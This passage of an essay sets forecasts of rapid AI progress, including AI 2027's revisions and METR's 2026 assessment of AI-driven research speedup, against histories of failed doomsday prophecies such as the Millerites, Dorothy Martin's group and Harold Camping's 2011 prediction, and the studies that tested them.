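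The 65% figure comes from averaging the predictions by category first. When they weighted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They also found an error in a graph they had shared when the scenario came out. The length of tasks AI could complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the faulty curve, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model, which they had meant to show.

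*AI 2027* forecasts an intelligence explosion driven by AI speeding up AI research, so its most important miss is the size of that speedup. At the end of 2025, the two graders found the speedup well behind the forecast, at roughly the level they had originally thought it had reached when the story begins. They had since lowered their estimate of that starting point, so the gap partly reflects an error about the starting level rather than slow progress afterward.

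In August the group raised its estimate of AI progress from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. The two estimates are not directly comparable because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, which has little bearing on how fast the technology advances. The group also conceded that China had not merged its AI companies into a single national effort, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

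### The update of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) most recently revised their forecasts on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder. It is reached when a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their medians for AGI were now around the end of 2027, about a year away.

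Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined score of many tests, and that from October 2025 they gained about 29, or 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that AI itself now caused about 80% of the increase. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The forecasters reproduced the trend of *AI 2027* and found that it reached that speed only in April 2027. By this measure, events had gone from being behind the scenario to being five months ahead of it.

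The forecasters said this surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They applied several methods to the new figure. Their own model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Projecting the growth of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and projecting the speedup Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028.

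Nearly all of these methods rely on figures from a single company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

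In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he largely endorsed METR's findings at first but then changed his mind. He thinks Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as a cause. He also distrusts the staff polls in which employees reported working up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the true speedup were 7, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the newest AI instead of a much older model. By the same calculation, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3.

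His other objection is that METR's measurements don't address what would follow from automated research. Many people who expect AGI late already accept that AI could automate AI research. They doubt that an AI which excels at that work would quickly master everything else, because other fields need data that take time to collect. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly thinks the findings strongly support earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately support the view that progress would then keep accelerating.

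Others reacted more strongly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the default. By November 19, the military news site Defense One had published Croxton’s (2026) *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a headline saying that superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year".

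### Surveys and other forecasters

Kokotajlo's group is small and unusually focused on early dates, so its revisions may not be typical. The largest surveys of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. Those dates were 45, 38 and 24 years away when the surveys were run.

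Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations being fully automatable until 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap shows that many researchers are not firmly committed to these dates.

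Experts surveyed more recently still expect AGI much later than Kokotajlo does. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how to score AI predictions, describes a panel of experts and proven forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026. Their median forecast for AGI was 2050, with AGI defined as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. They answered half a year before METR's assessment and may have changed their forecasts since. Lee contrasts them with the investor Nathan Benaich, who ended his list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Benaich does grade his predictions every year, and he counted two of his previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

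A forecaster at Redwood Research also revised his dates in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he moved them later because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. The following year, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he moved them earlier again and identified his mistake. He had expected AI to manage programming tasks about four times longer when the results are easy to check, but the actual ratio was around twenty.

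Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, so its forecast will be the first to be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, tries to state the prediction precisely enough to score, and concludes that it will probably turn out wrong.

### Revising a forecast and resetting a date

Kokotajlo has moved his median forecast both earlier and later, each time before the date arrived, and published his reasons. Prophets, by contrast, usually reset a date only after it has passed, and always to a later one. Because Kokotajlo gives probabilities, readers can also check his forecasts against a fixed question. In November 2020 he gave the point of no return a 50% chance of coming by 2030, and in January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If 2030 ends without either, both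 forecasts will count against him, however many updates he has published in between.

His group also made intermediate predictions about revenue and test scores, which a reader in 2025 could check within months. The first results showed that the forecasts were too early. A group that only wanted to defend its predicted date would be unlikely to have published the 65% figure, or to have admitted that its model gave less than a 4% chance to what it thinks has now happened.

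Other features are closer to prophecy. The year in the title has stayed the same while the medians have changed, and the November update's headline said the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". Readers who remember one number will think the group was right all along, although that January Kokotajlo's median was three years later. The main milestone has also changed, from superhuman coder to Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher. There were good reasons for each change, but each makes it harder to compare forecasts from year to year. The forecasters also choose which of their own predictions to grade and how to average them.

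The record is weakest on extinction. Revenue, test scores and research speed are evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but none of them measures whether it would kill anyone. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though a review of that kind can only cover systems that already exist. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for faster research.

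Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of killing everyone. Together these give a 6% chance of extinction. If fast progress persuades her to raise the 30% to 60%, her extinction estimate doubles to 12%. She has a record of graded predictions supporting the 60%, but the 20% is still the same guess.

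## Histories of prophecies whose date passed

The dates in today's best-known AI forecasts have not yet passed. Researchers have had to study religious groups to learn what people do when a predicted date for the end passes, and for decades they relied on a single book about a flying-saucer group near Chicago. Newly opened papers suggest that the book's account of the group is wrong.

### The Millerites

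William Miller, an American student of the Bible, expected Christ to return in about 1843. He based the date on the Book of Daniel, which says that 2,300 days will pass before the cleansing of the sanctuary. Miller took the days as years and counted from 457 BC to reach 1843. He should have reached 1844, because there was no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1. After two revisions, his movement, by then an estimated 50,000 people, settled on October 22, 1844.

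Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, describes how believers in Port Gibson, New York, spent October 22 in a barn belonging to Hiram Edson. They waited until midnight, and at dawn some of them went home. Edson prayed with the rest, and they set out to comfort other disappointed believers, not to win converts. On the way, Edson thought of a new interpretation. Millerites had expected Christ, as high priest, to leave the heavenly temple and come to earth. Edson concluded from the Letter to the Hebrews that Christ had instead entered the temple's inner room that day, to finish work there before coming to earth. On this reading, Miller had calculated the date correctly, but the event had happened in heaven, where nobody could see it.

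Miller wrote, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment." Some of his followers set new dates, including one in 1854, but fewer people accepted each one. Others still expected Christ soon but set no date. Those who accepted Edson's reading became the Seventh-day Adventists.

Melton thinks most Millerites gradually came to accept Edson's view, though he gives no count. *When Prophecy Fails*, the book about the saucer group, claims that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton mocks this claim and points to the several million Adventists of his own day. But those millions joined long after 1844. Their numbers show that a church can grow from a failed prophecy, but give little evidence of how many of the people who waited that night kept their faith in it.

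### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. In 1954 she said they had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her main supporters were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group along with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

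The psychologists were testing a theory that people feel discomfort, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance, when something they believe conflicts with something they can see. A person who has lost a job over a prophecy cannot easily give up the belief, so she may relieve the discomfort by persuading others that it was true. They expected this only under five conditions. Members must hold the belief deeply, have done things for it that are hard to undo, and have the support of other believers. The prediction must also be specific, and its failure undeniable.

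*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that everything went as the theory predicted. The followers removed the metal from their clothes, practiced a password and waited, but no saucer came. Early on December 21, Martin received a new message saying that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned most reporters away now telephoned the newspapers. The psychologists concluded that the failure had strengthened the group's belief and set off a burst of recruiting, and they suggested that Christianity might have spread for a similar reason after the crucifixion.

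Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this account against Festinger's papers, including a box only recently opened to researchers, and found that the group had been recruiting for months. In May 1954 Martin recorded a message telling her to "spread the news, tell the story". Laughead sent an announcement of the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did in September. On December 18 Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

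The psychologists also classified similar visits differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery-plot salesman who came to the door. The book places this in a period of little recruiting. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first expected, Martin spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, and the book cites this as an example of the group's new energy.

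Riecken, a psychologist, took part in the events he was observing. Martin's followers called him Brother Henry and believed he had a high spiritual rank. When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed and told him, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back in and made a show of announcing that his doubts were gone. Immediately afterwards, Martin brightened and wrote the message about the light, which is the best-known reinterpretation in the study of failed prophecy.

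The belief did not last either. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Within two years she was citing the New Testament to say that nobody could know the hour, the undated claim Augustine had defended. The group broke up. Her later followers collected her teachings in twenty-four volumes, which contain no defense of the flood prophecy or of the explanation for its failure.

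### Objections to Kelly's account

The historian Aaron Gulyas, interviewed for The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that the psychologists were asking about a particular prophecy and never expected disappointed Millerites to give up Christianity, so continued belief in UFOs should not count as the survival of Martin's prophecy. That is fair, although it also means that Martin's closest followers kept most of their worldview after the date passed.

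The Debrief points out that Martin's recantation was also not a plain admission of error. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted, which sounds a lot like Edson. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted, and relies on their silence about the flood in later articles and interviews.

The cause of the group's collapse is also unclear. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of confinement in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting accusations of insanity in court. The psychologists blamed these troubles for the collapse. Small saucer clubs also tended to fall apart within months even when they had predicted nothing. Kelly has good evidence that belief in the prophecy did not last, but much weaker evidence that its failure destroyed the group.

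He goes further and says that the psychologists knew their main claims were false. Their notes prove that they interfered and left out evidence of early recruiting. It is harder to establish whether they disbelieved their own conclusion, since people can deceive themselves about a theory.

Defenders of dissonance theory reply that it never depended on this one group. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column responding to press coverage of the affair, cites thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and those who accepted it as genuine then expressed a stronger belief in his divinity. The column adds that the theory never implied that belief always intensifies or that the effect lasts forever. This is a reasonable defense of the theory as psychology, but it does not support using Martin's group to explain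 how a religion could outlive its founding prediction by centuries.

### Other groups in other shelters

Researchers who looked for the same pattern elsewhere mostly failed to find it. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group whose prophet, Mrs. Shepard, seemed to have foretold a nuclear attack. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that 135 members went into fallout shelters and 103 stayed for 42 days. They came out as convinced as before but made no effort to recruit, even though reporters were waiting to hear from them.

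Balch and his students observed a second case from inside the group. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor who led a small Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana, announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. About 150 people in four states made plans to take shelter. The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions and had recruited actively for years, so it should have fit his theory if any group did.

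When the hour passed, people in the main shelter said almost nothing, and a large party went out to dinner. Jensen moved the date of the war to May 7 and then to May 22 or 23, but by the third date nobody seemed to believe him. Attendance at the sect's feasts fell from eighty on the eve of the first date to thirty-six at the next feast, in mid-May, and eleven at one in late September. Recruiting almost stopped. After six months, only four of the Missoula believers had lost faith in Jensen, but everyone in the Arkansas branch and most believers in Colorado and Wyoming had.

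Balch and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to what happened in the first hours. Mrs. Shepard's followers could talk between shelters by intercom, heard one explanation and faced the press together. Jensen's followers were scattered, and he did not gather them for seventeen days. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers also relied on the 1956 account of Martin's group as a case of quick recovery. Without that case, they are comparing only two groups that differed in many other ways.

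The Jehovah's Witnesses have lived through more important prophetic dates than most religious groups, including 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975. In *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff* (1989), Singelenberg found that Dutch Witnesses preached with much more zeal as 1975 approached. According to Kelly, Singelenberg also found that the failed prophecy hurt their recruiting, and the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt had reported in 1970 that earlier dates had the same effect. A prophesied date therefore seems to attract members until it passes, after which recruiting suffers.

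*How Prophecy Succeeds* attributes the Witnesses' changes of date more to new readings of biblical chronology than to failed predictions. The two causes are hard to separate, since a failed date is a good reason to recheck the chronology. The Witnesses also reinterpreted the troublesome phrase in Mark about the "generation" that would not pass away.

### Why the survivors misled the reviewers

Melton concluded in 1985 that times of testing usually strengthen religious groups. Lorne Dawson reviewed the literature in 1999 and agreed that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Both relied largely on groups that researchers had been able to study, and a group that lasts leaves more books, members and archives than one that breaks up in a month.

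Suppose 100 groups set a date and 20 survive its failure. Historians later find records of 15 of the survivors, but of only 4 of the 80 groups that collapsed. Because of this survivorship bias, they will conclude that 15 of 19 groups, or 79%, survived, when the true figure is 20%.

Kelly found errors in the cases as well. Of five groups that Melton cites as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it was defunct. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the most common outcome in the published cases is that the group ends, even before allowing for cases that were never published. He adds that groups do better if they base their date on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than if they rely on one person's revelations.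 The Millerites fit this pattern, since they could reject Miller's interpretation of the Bible without rejecting the Bible itself.

Calling a failed date "fatal" to a group is still too strong without a comparison. Many new groups that never set a date also disappear, so a researcher would need to compare similar groups with and without one to know how much harm a failed date does.

### How groups explain a missed date

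Zygmunt identified three ways groups explain a failed prophecy. They may admit they got the date wrong, blame some person or force for interfering, or insist that the prophecy came true after all. Melton thinks groups nearly always end up with the last explanation.

Jensen's sect used all of them. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty dates that Jensen and his deputy Neal Chase set between 1979 and 1995, most of them for the destruction of New York. Chase often said he had miscalculated. He had predicted that a nuclear bomb would hit the city on November 29, 1992, and three months later terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center. Chase then found a verse in Daniel about "a season and a time", took a season to be three months, and added that to his date.

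A prophecy is harder to refute if its fulfilment is said to be invisible. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, an English prophet aged 64, announced that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh. Several doctors said she was pregnant, but no child came and she soon died. Her follower George Turner taught that Shiloh had gone directly from the womb to heaven. He later predicted that the child would return in 1820, and lost his authority when that failed. John Wroe, who took over, said that Shiloh would return after a period of testing with no fixed end. Jensen also claimed an invisible fulfilment in 1986, when Halley's comet did not hit the earth as he had predicted, by saying that a "spiritual stone" had struck it instead.

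Martin's message about the light belongs to a different type, in which the faithful have averted the catastrophe or God has granted a reprieve. Chase said that God had spared New York out of mercy. Leaders also described failed dates as tests, and Jensen came to call 1980 "God's fire drill". Mrs. Shepard's followers reread her recorded prophecies and decided that she had never predicted an attack. Chase said that he only made predictions, which could be mistaken, whereas prophecies came from God. He also said that it would have been wrong to keep silent when so many signs pointed to disaster.

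By October 1994 Chase was claiming "a 100 percent track record". His followers had mostly stopped preparing for his dates. They still belonged to the sect and expected a war, but they had learned to treat each prediction as something that might or might not come true, and went on with their lives.

### "Every doomsday prediction has been wrong"

Many people dismiss AI warnings by arguing that all earlier predictions of doom failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces such predictions about technology from the bombers of the 1930s through nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to AI. The essay acknowledges that the reasoning behind each prediction needs separate evaluation, but suggests that a common pattern may lie behind them all.

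Some predictions on that list did fail. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, chiefly from the air. Bombers burned whole cities in that war, but civilization survived. The warning that a full nuclear war would end civilization is untested, because nobody has fought one. Air in rich countries grew cleaner partly because governments forced industry to cut pollution. A tally that counts every disaster that didn't happen as a false alarm will therefore include some warnings that helped prevent the disaster.

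The record shows that people predict the end far more often than it could come, so the mere existence of a prediction is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose that somebody would predict doom in every decade that ended in disaster, and in 99 out of 100 decades that did not. Hearing a prediction would then raise the odds of disaster by only about 1 percent. But the false alarms don't make disaster any less likely than if everyone had kept quiet, so other evidence has to settle the question.

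Extinction also differs from other predicted events because nobody could look back on a correct prediction of it. A man who has survived five rounds of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, can truthfully say that everyone who warned him was wrong. His chance of surviving was (5/6)⁵, or about 40%. Survival would have been certain with an empty gun, and therefore 2.5 times as likely, so an onlooker would have some reason to suspect that the gun was empty. Philosophers disagree about whether the player may reason in the same way, since he could not have observed any other result. Even if he may, a factor of 2.5 is weak evidence that it is safe to play again.

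Survivors can check predictions of disasters smaller than extinction, so these predictions are a better test of a doomsayer's judgment. Many people would have survived the famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted, for example. Some politicians in the 1930s correctly predicted that cities would be bombed but greatly overestimated the effects.

Even a long list of failed prophecies is little evidence about the risk of extinction, because most of them did not involve a real danger that humanity survived. Miller's arithmetic, for example, had no connection to anything that could have ended the world, so humanity escaped nothing when October 22, 1844 passed. The relevant cases for AI would be ones in which someone built a machine far more capable than people, and there have been none.

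A failed prediction counts against the method that produced it. Miller's failure is a reason to distrust the next person who counts years from Daniel, but it has no bearing on whether developers can control what an AI system aims at. Ehrlich is a better example for a skeptic about AI. He projected population growth and underestimated how much food people would learn to produce. Anyone who projects the abilities of AI but assumes that safety methods and governments won't change is open to the same criticism. But a skeptic who makes this criticism has to argue from facts about AI which response will come and why it will be enough.

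### When an AI warning would have failed

A dated AI forecast, such as Aschenbrenner's, is wrong if the date passes without the predicted event. A conditional warning, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, can be proven wrong only after somebody builds the AI it describes.

Their defenders could use most of the prophets' explanations, and in some circumstances they would be right to.

| Explanation | What an AI forecaster could say | What would make it more than an excuse |
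|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | Progress was slower than I assumed | She names the mistaken assumption and corrects every forecast that used it |
| Invisible fulfilment | We have already passed the point of no return | She listed visible signs of it in advance, and they have appeared |
| Catastrophe averted | Companies slowed down because of the warnings | There is a record of the slowdown, and it was long enough to explain the delay |
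| Duty to warn | The risk was too serious to keep quiet about | She gave a modest probability at the time |
| Never a prediction | It was only a scenario | She published her actual forecast alongside it |

Kokotajlo and his colleagues can fairly use the last of these for *AI 2027*, because most of their median forecasts were later than 2027. It would not help a writer who said "will" and acknowledged uncertainty only afterwards. Chase, too, began adding disclaimers after a run of failed predictions.

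When a date passes, AI forecasters are most tempted to claim that their prediction came true invisibly, because the point of no return could really pass without anyone noticing. A forecaster who had expected it by 2030 could say in 2031 that it had passed, that the labs were now too powerful to stop, and that extinction was only a matter of time. Like Hiram Edson's claim that Christ had entered the inner room of a heavenly sanctuary in 1844, this would be consistent with nothing visibly changing. The forecaster can avoid this problem by saying in advance what people will no longer be able to do after the date, such as pass a law that halts a training run. If a government then passes such a law and the companies obey it, the forecast was wrong.

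The claim that a warning averted the catastrophe is easier to defend for AI than it was for Martin. She could not point to any process by which a few people in Oak Park might hold back a flood, whereas a treaty or a canceled training run would leave evidence, such as documents, unused computers and complaints from investors. That evidence would explain why superintelligence was late, but it would not show that superintelligence would have killed anyone.

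## Experiments on what a near date does to choices and opinions

Historians of failed prophecies usually have to take believers' word for how certain they were before the date, though some may only have been saying what their friends expected to hear. In May 2011 four economists used money to test whether people who said the world was about to end meant it. Other researchers have since tested whether merely reading about a near danger changes people's minds.

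### Camping's date

Harold Camping, a retired civil engineer, ran Family Radio, a Christian network based in Oakland, California. According to Augenblick and colleagues, the network had 164 stations and relays in the United States and assets of well over $100 million. Camping took listeners' questions about the Bible on a weekday program called "Open Forum".

Camping dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC. In Genesis, God warns Noah seven days before the rain, and the second letter of Peter says that a thousand years are like a day, so he took the seven days to mean 7,000 years as well. Counting from 4990 BC, and allowing for the missing year zero, which William Miller had overlooked, he reached 2011. To find the day, he counted 722,500 days from April 1, AD 33, his date for the crucifixion.

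Camping said that on May 21 God would take the saved to heaven, in an event called the Rapture, and great earthquakes would begin. Everyone else would suffer for five months, until God destroyed the world on October 21. Camping had earlier named a day in September 1994, in a book whose title ended with a question mark, but this time he said there was no doubt. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign, which included 2,000 billboards in more than forty countries. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn put the number at more than 5,000 and reported that some followers had given retirement savings or college funds to the campaign.

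### Five dollars now or up to $500 later

Augenblick and colleagues set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda on May 8 and May 15, and another outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco on May 14. They gave each participant $5 in cash, then offered a choice between another $5 at once and a larger sum in four weeks. The later payment was a check that nobody could cash until June, so it would be worthless if Camping was right.

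Each person saw a picture of fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The smallest amount she circled was her cutoff. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether her choices would count. If her choices counted, a researcher drew a ball from a bag. If she had circled the amount on it, she received a check for that amount, postdated by four weeks. If not, she received $5 immediately.

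This procedure, called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, rewards honest answers because the ball sets the payment and a participant's cutoff only decides whether she accepts it. Suppose a woman would accept $20 in June but circles only amounts of $50 or more, hoping for a better deal. If the $30 ball comes up, she gets $5 even though she would have preferred the $30.

The cutoff also gives an estimate of how strongly a person believes in the Rapture. Someone who is neutral about risk should be indifferent between the two payments when

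5 = *δ* × *p* × *V*,

where *V* is her cutoff, *p* is the probability she gives to the world carrying on as usual, and *δ* is what a dollar in four weeks is worth to her today if it does. The median Adventist had a cutoff of $7. If Adventists were sure that the world would still be there in June, *δ* was 5/7. A follower of Camping who was equally patient should then have asked for $14 if she gave the Rapture a 50% chance, and for $70 if she gave it 90%.

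The economists analyzed the choices of 23 followers and 29 Adventists. They excluded four other people from Camping's meetings: a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment, and two visitors who were only observing. Of the 23 followers, 22 had a cutoff of at least $500, and the other would have accepted $200. A cutoff of $500 makes *p* equal to 7/500, or 1.4%, so those 22 gave the Rapture a probability of at least 98.6%. Even the follower who would have accepted $200 gave it a probability of 96.5%.

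The followers' certainty cost them money. A person who would accept any amount of $5 or more could expect $79 from the ball, so a follower who held out for more than $500 gave up about $74 on average if her choices counted. The researchers randomly gave some people a 50% chance that their choices would count and others a 6% chance, so the expected cost was about $37 for the first group and less than $5 for the second. The followers chose the same way in both groups.

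Augenblick and colleagues tested the idea that people choose their religious beliefs, as in Pascal's wager, where a person gives up little by believing in God and may gain heaven. If so, people who are close to rejecting a belief should drop it when they have to give up more to hold it. The results don't support this theory over the simpler one that Camping's arithmetic had convinced his followers, because convinced people would also have kept their belief regardless of what they had to give up. The economists suggest that none of the 23 was close to rejecting the belief, or that the sample was too small to include anyone who was.

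The experiment is much better evidence that the followers were sincere. They chose in private, so someone only pretending could have circled $50 without her friends finding out. But about half of those who read the consent form declined to take part, some because the game seemed like gambling or like work on the Sabbath. All the participants had come to hear Camping in person within two weeks of the date, so the result is weak evidence about the many radio listeners who may have been half persuaded.

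### Dated and undated belief

On average, the Adventists gave about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetimes. Yet they valued later payments much as ordinary subjects do in laboratory studies. One could conclude that belief in a near but undated end doesn't affect what people do.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. If an Adventist spreads her 40% evenly over the next forty years, she gives the end a 1% chance of coming each year and less than a 0.1% chance in any four weeks. That should raise her cutoff from $7 by about half a cent, which is too little for the game to detect, however sincere her belief. A check payable in twenty years would have been a better test, because by her estimate it would have a 20% chance of being worthless.

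The same calculation applies to people who fear AI. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within a year should want at least $5.56 in a year to give up $5 today, before allowing for ordinary impatience. The method can expose people who claim to be nearly certain of an early date but don't mean it, though it is almost useless for checking the sincerity of someone who spreads their probability over a wide range of dates.

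The contrast also can't show that having a date made Camping's followers certain, because nobody assigned people at random to Family Radio or to the Adventist church. People who wanted certainty may have looked for a preacher who offered it, while others who heard the same broadcasts stayed away. About 80% of the Adventists had heard of the prophecy, and very few accepted it. Some followers had also quit jobs or spent savings by then, which could have made doubt harder to bear.

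The groups also differed in two ways, since Camping's followers had a date and were certain of it. Someone who gave May 21 a 10% chance would have had a date without the certainty, and her cutoff would have been less than $8.

### After May 21

The economists had promised anonymity and could not contact the followers again, so they collected all 1,538 messages that members of an online forum about the prophecy had posted in the month before May 21 and the month after. The Rapture was supposed to begin at sunset near New Zealand and follow the sunset around the world. Two hours after that first sunset, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would begin at midnight in Jerusalem instead. When midnight passed there, someone pointed out that he had forgotten daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new times, usually within a day, until Camping offered his own explanation.

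He did so on his program on Monday, May 23. The Christian Science Monitor's *Doomsday date was miscalculated, says Harold Camping* describes his hands shaking as he pinned on his microphone. He said that an invisible spiritual judgment had taken place on May 21. His scheme had always included October 21, though many newspapers reported that he had moved the end of the world to that date. He kept his dates but changed his account of what happened in May, much as Hiram Edson did in 1844.

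For Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse* (2012), a reporter got to know about a dozen believers before the date and kept in touch with those who would still talk. Many of them decided that God had stopped offering salvation on May 21, so they no longer had any duty to warn people, and they waited quietly for October. Festinger's theory predicts that they would have recruited harder.

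Their memories also changed. Before May, an engineer in his mid-twenties who had left a job he loved told the reporter that this was not a prediction, "because a prediction has a potential for failure." Afterwards he maintained that he had never claimed to be certain, and he seemed surprised when the reporter read him the transcript. Believers' later accounts of how sure they had been are therefore poor evidence, which is a good reason to measure belief before the date.

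The reporter's impression was that people who had risked the most kept believing most firmly. A retired engineer who had spent over half a million dollars on advertisements and a painted motor home would not admit any doubt about October. But a young musician who had given up his job and his music and put his life on hold for four years lost much of his faith. A father of three apologized to his friends on Facebook after May, began to believe again as October approached, then concluded that he had been in a cult. A dozen cases can't settle whether sacrifice strengthens belief, especially since people who felt humiliated were probably less willing to keep talking.

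By October, Family Radio was refusing to speak to the press. MPR News' *Apocalypse redux* (2011) reports that Camping, who had suffered a stroke in June, still taught that God had completed the judgment on May 21. He gave up that position the following March in a letter reprinted in KQED's *Harold Camping Says Oops, My Bad; Full Text of Letter to Followers* (2012). He called his claim about the date "incorrect and sinful", said he had no interest in setting another date, and admitted that the critics who quoted Matthew 24:36 had been right. He still argued that the campaign had done good by getting people all over the world to talk about the Bible.

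He did not mention Vietnam, where thousands of Hmong Christians began gathering in late April 2011 near a village in the northwestern province of Dien Bien. According to Religion Dispatches' *The Other, Forgotten Apocalypse of 2011*, translated Family Radio broadcasts had told them that God would destroy the land of the sinful, and they expected to receive a land of their own. Human Rights Watch (2011) reported that troops and helicopters moved in on May 4 and 5, and cited unconfirmed reports of dozens killed or injured.

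Camping's date was probably not the only reason the Hmong crowd gathered. CSW (2011), a Christian human-rights group, notes that two men in the district were claiming to be messiahs, and that Hmong tradition already included a messiah who would found a Hmong kingdom. Still, the case shows how a date can do harm by bringing a crowd to one place at one time, where a government may treat the gathering as a rebellion. That harm has little to do with how firmly people believe the date.

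### Telling people a year

Camping's followers had lived with their date for months or years, but most people who encounter a prediction that AI will transform the world by a certain year read it once, in a news story. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of that brief exposure, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes their findings.

In March 2024, researchers surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", meaning AI able to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The forecast year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were, and said whether they supported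 measures such as limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income.

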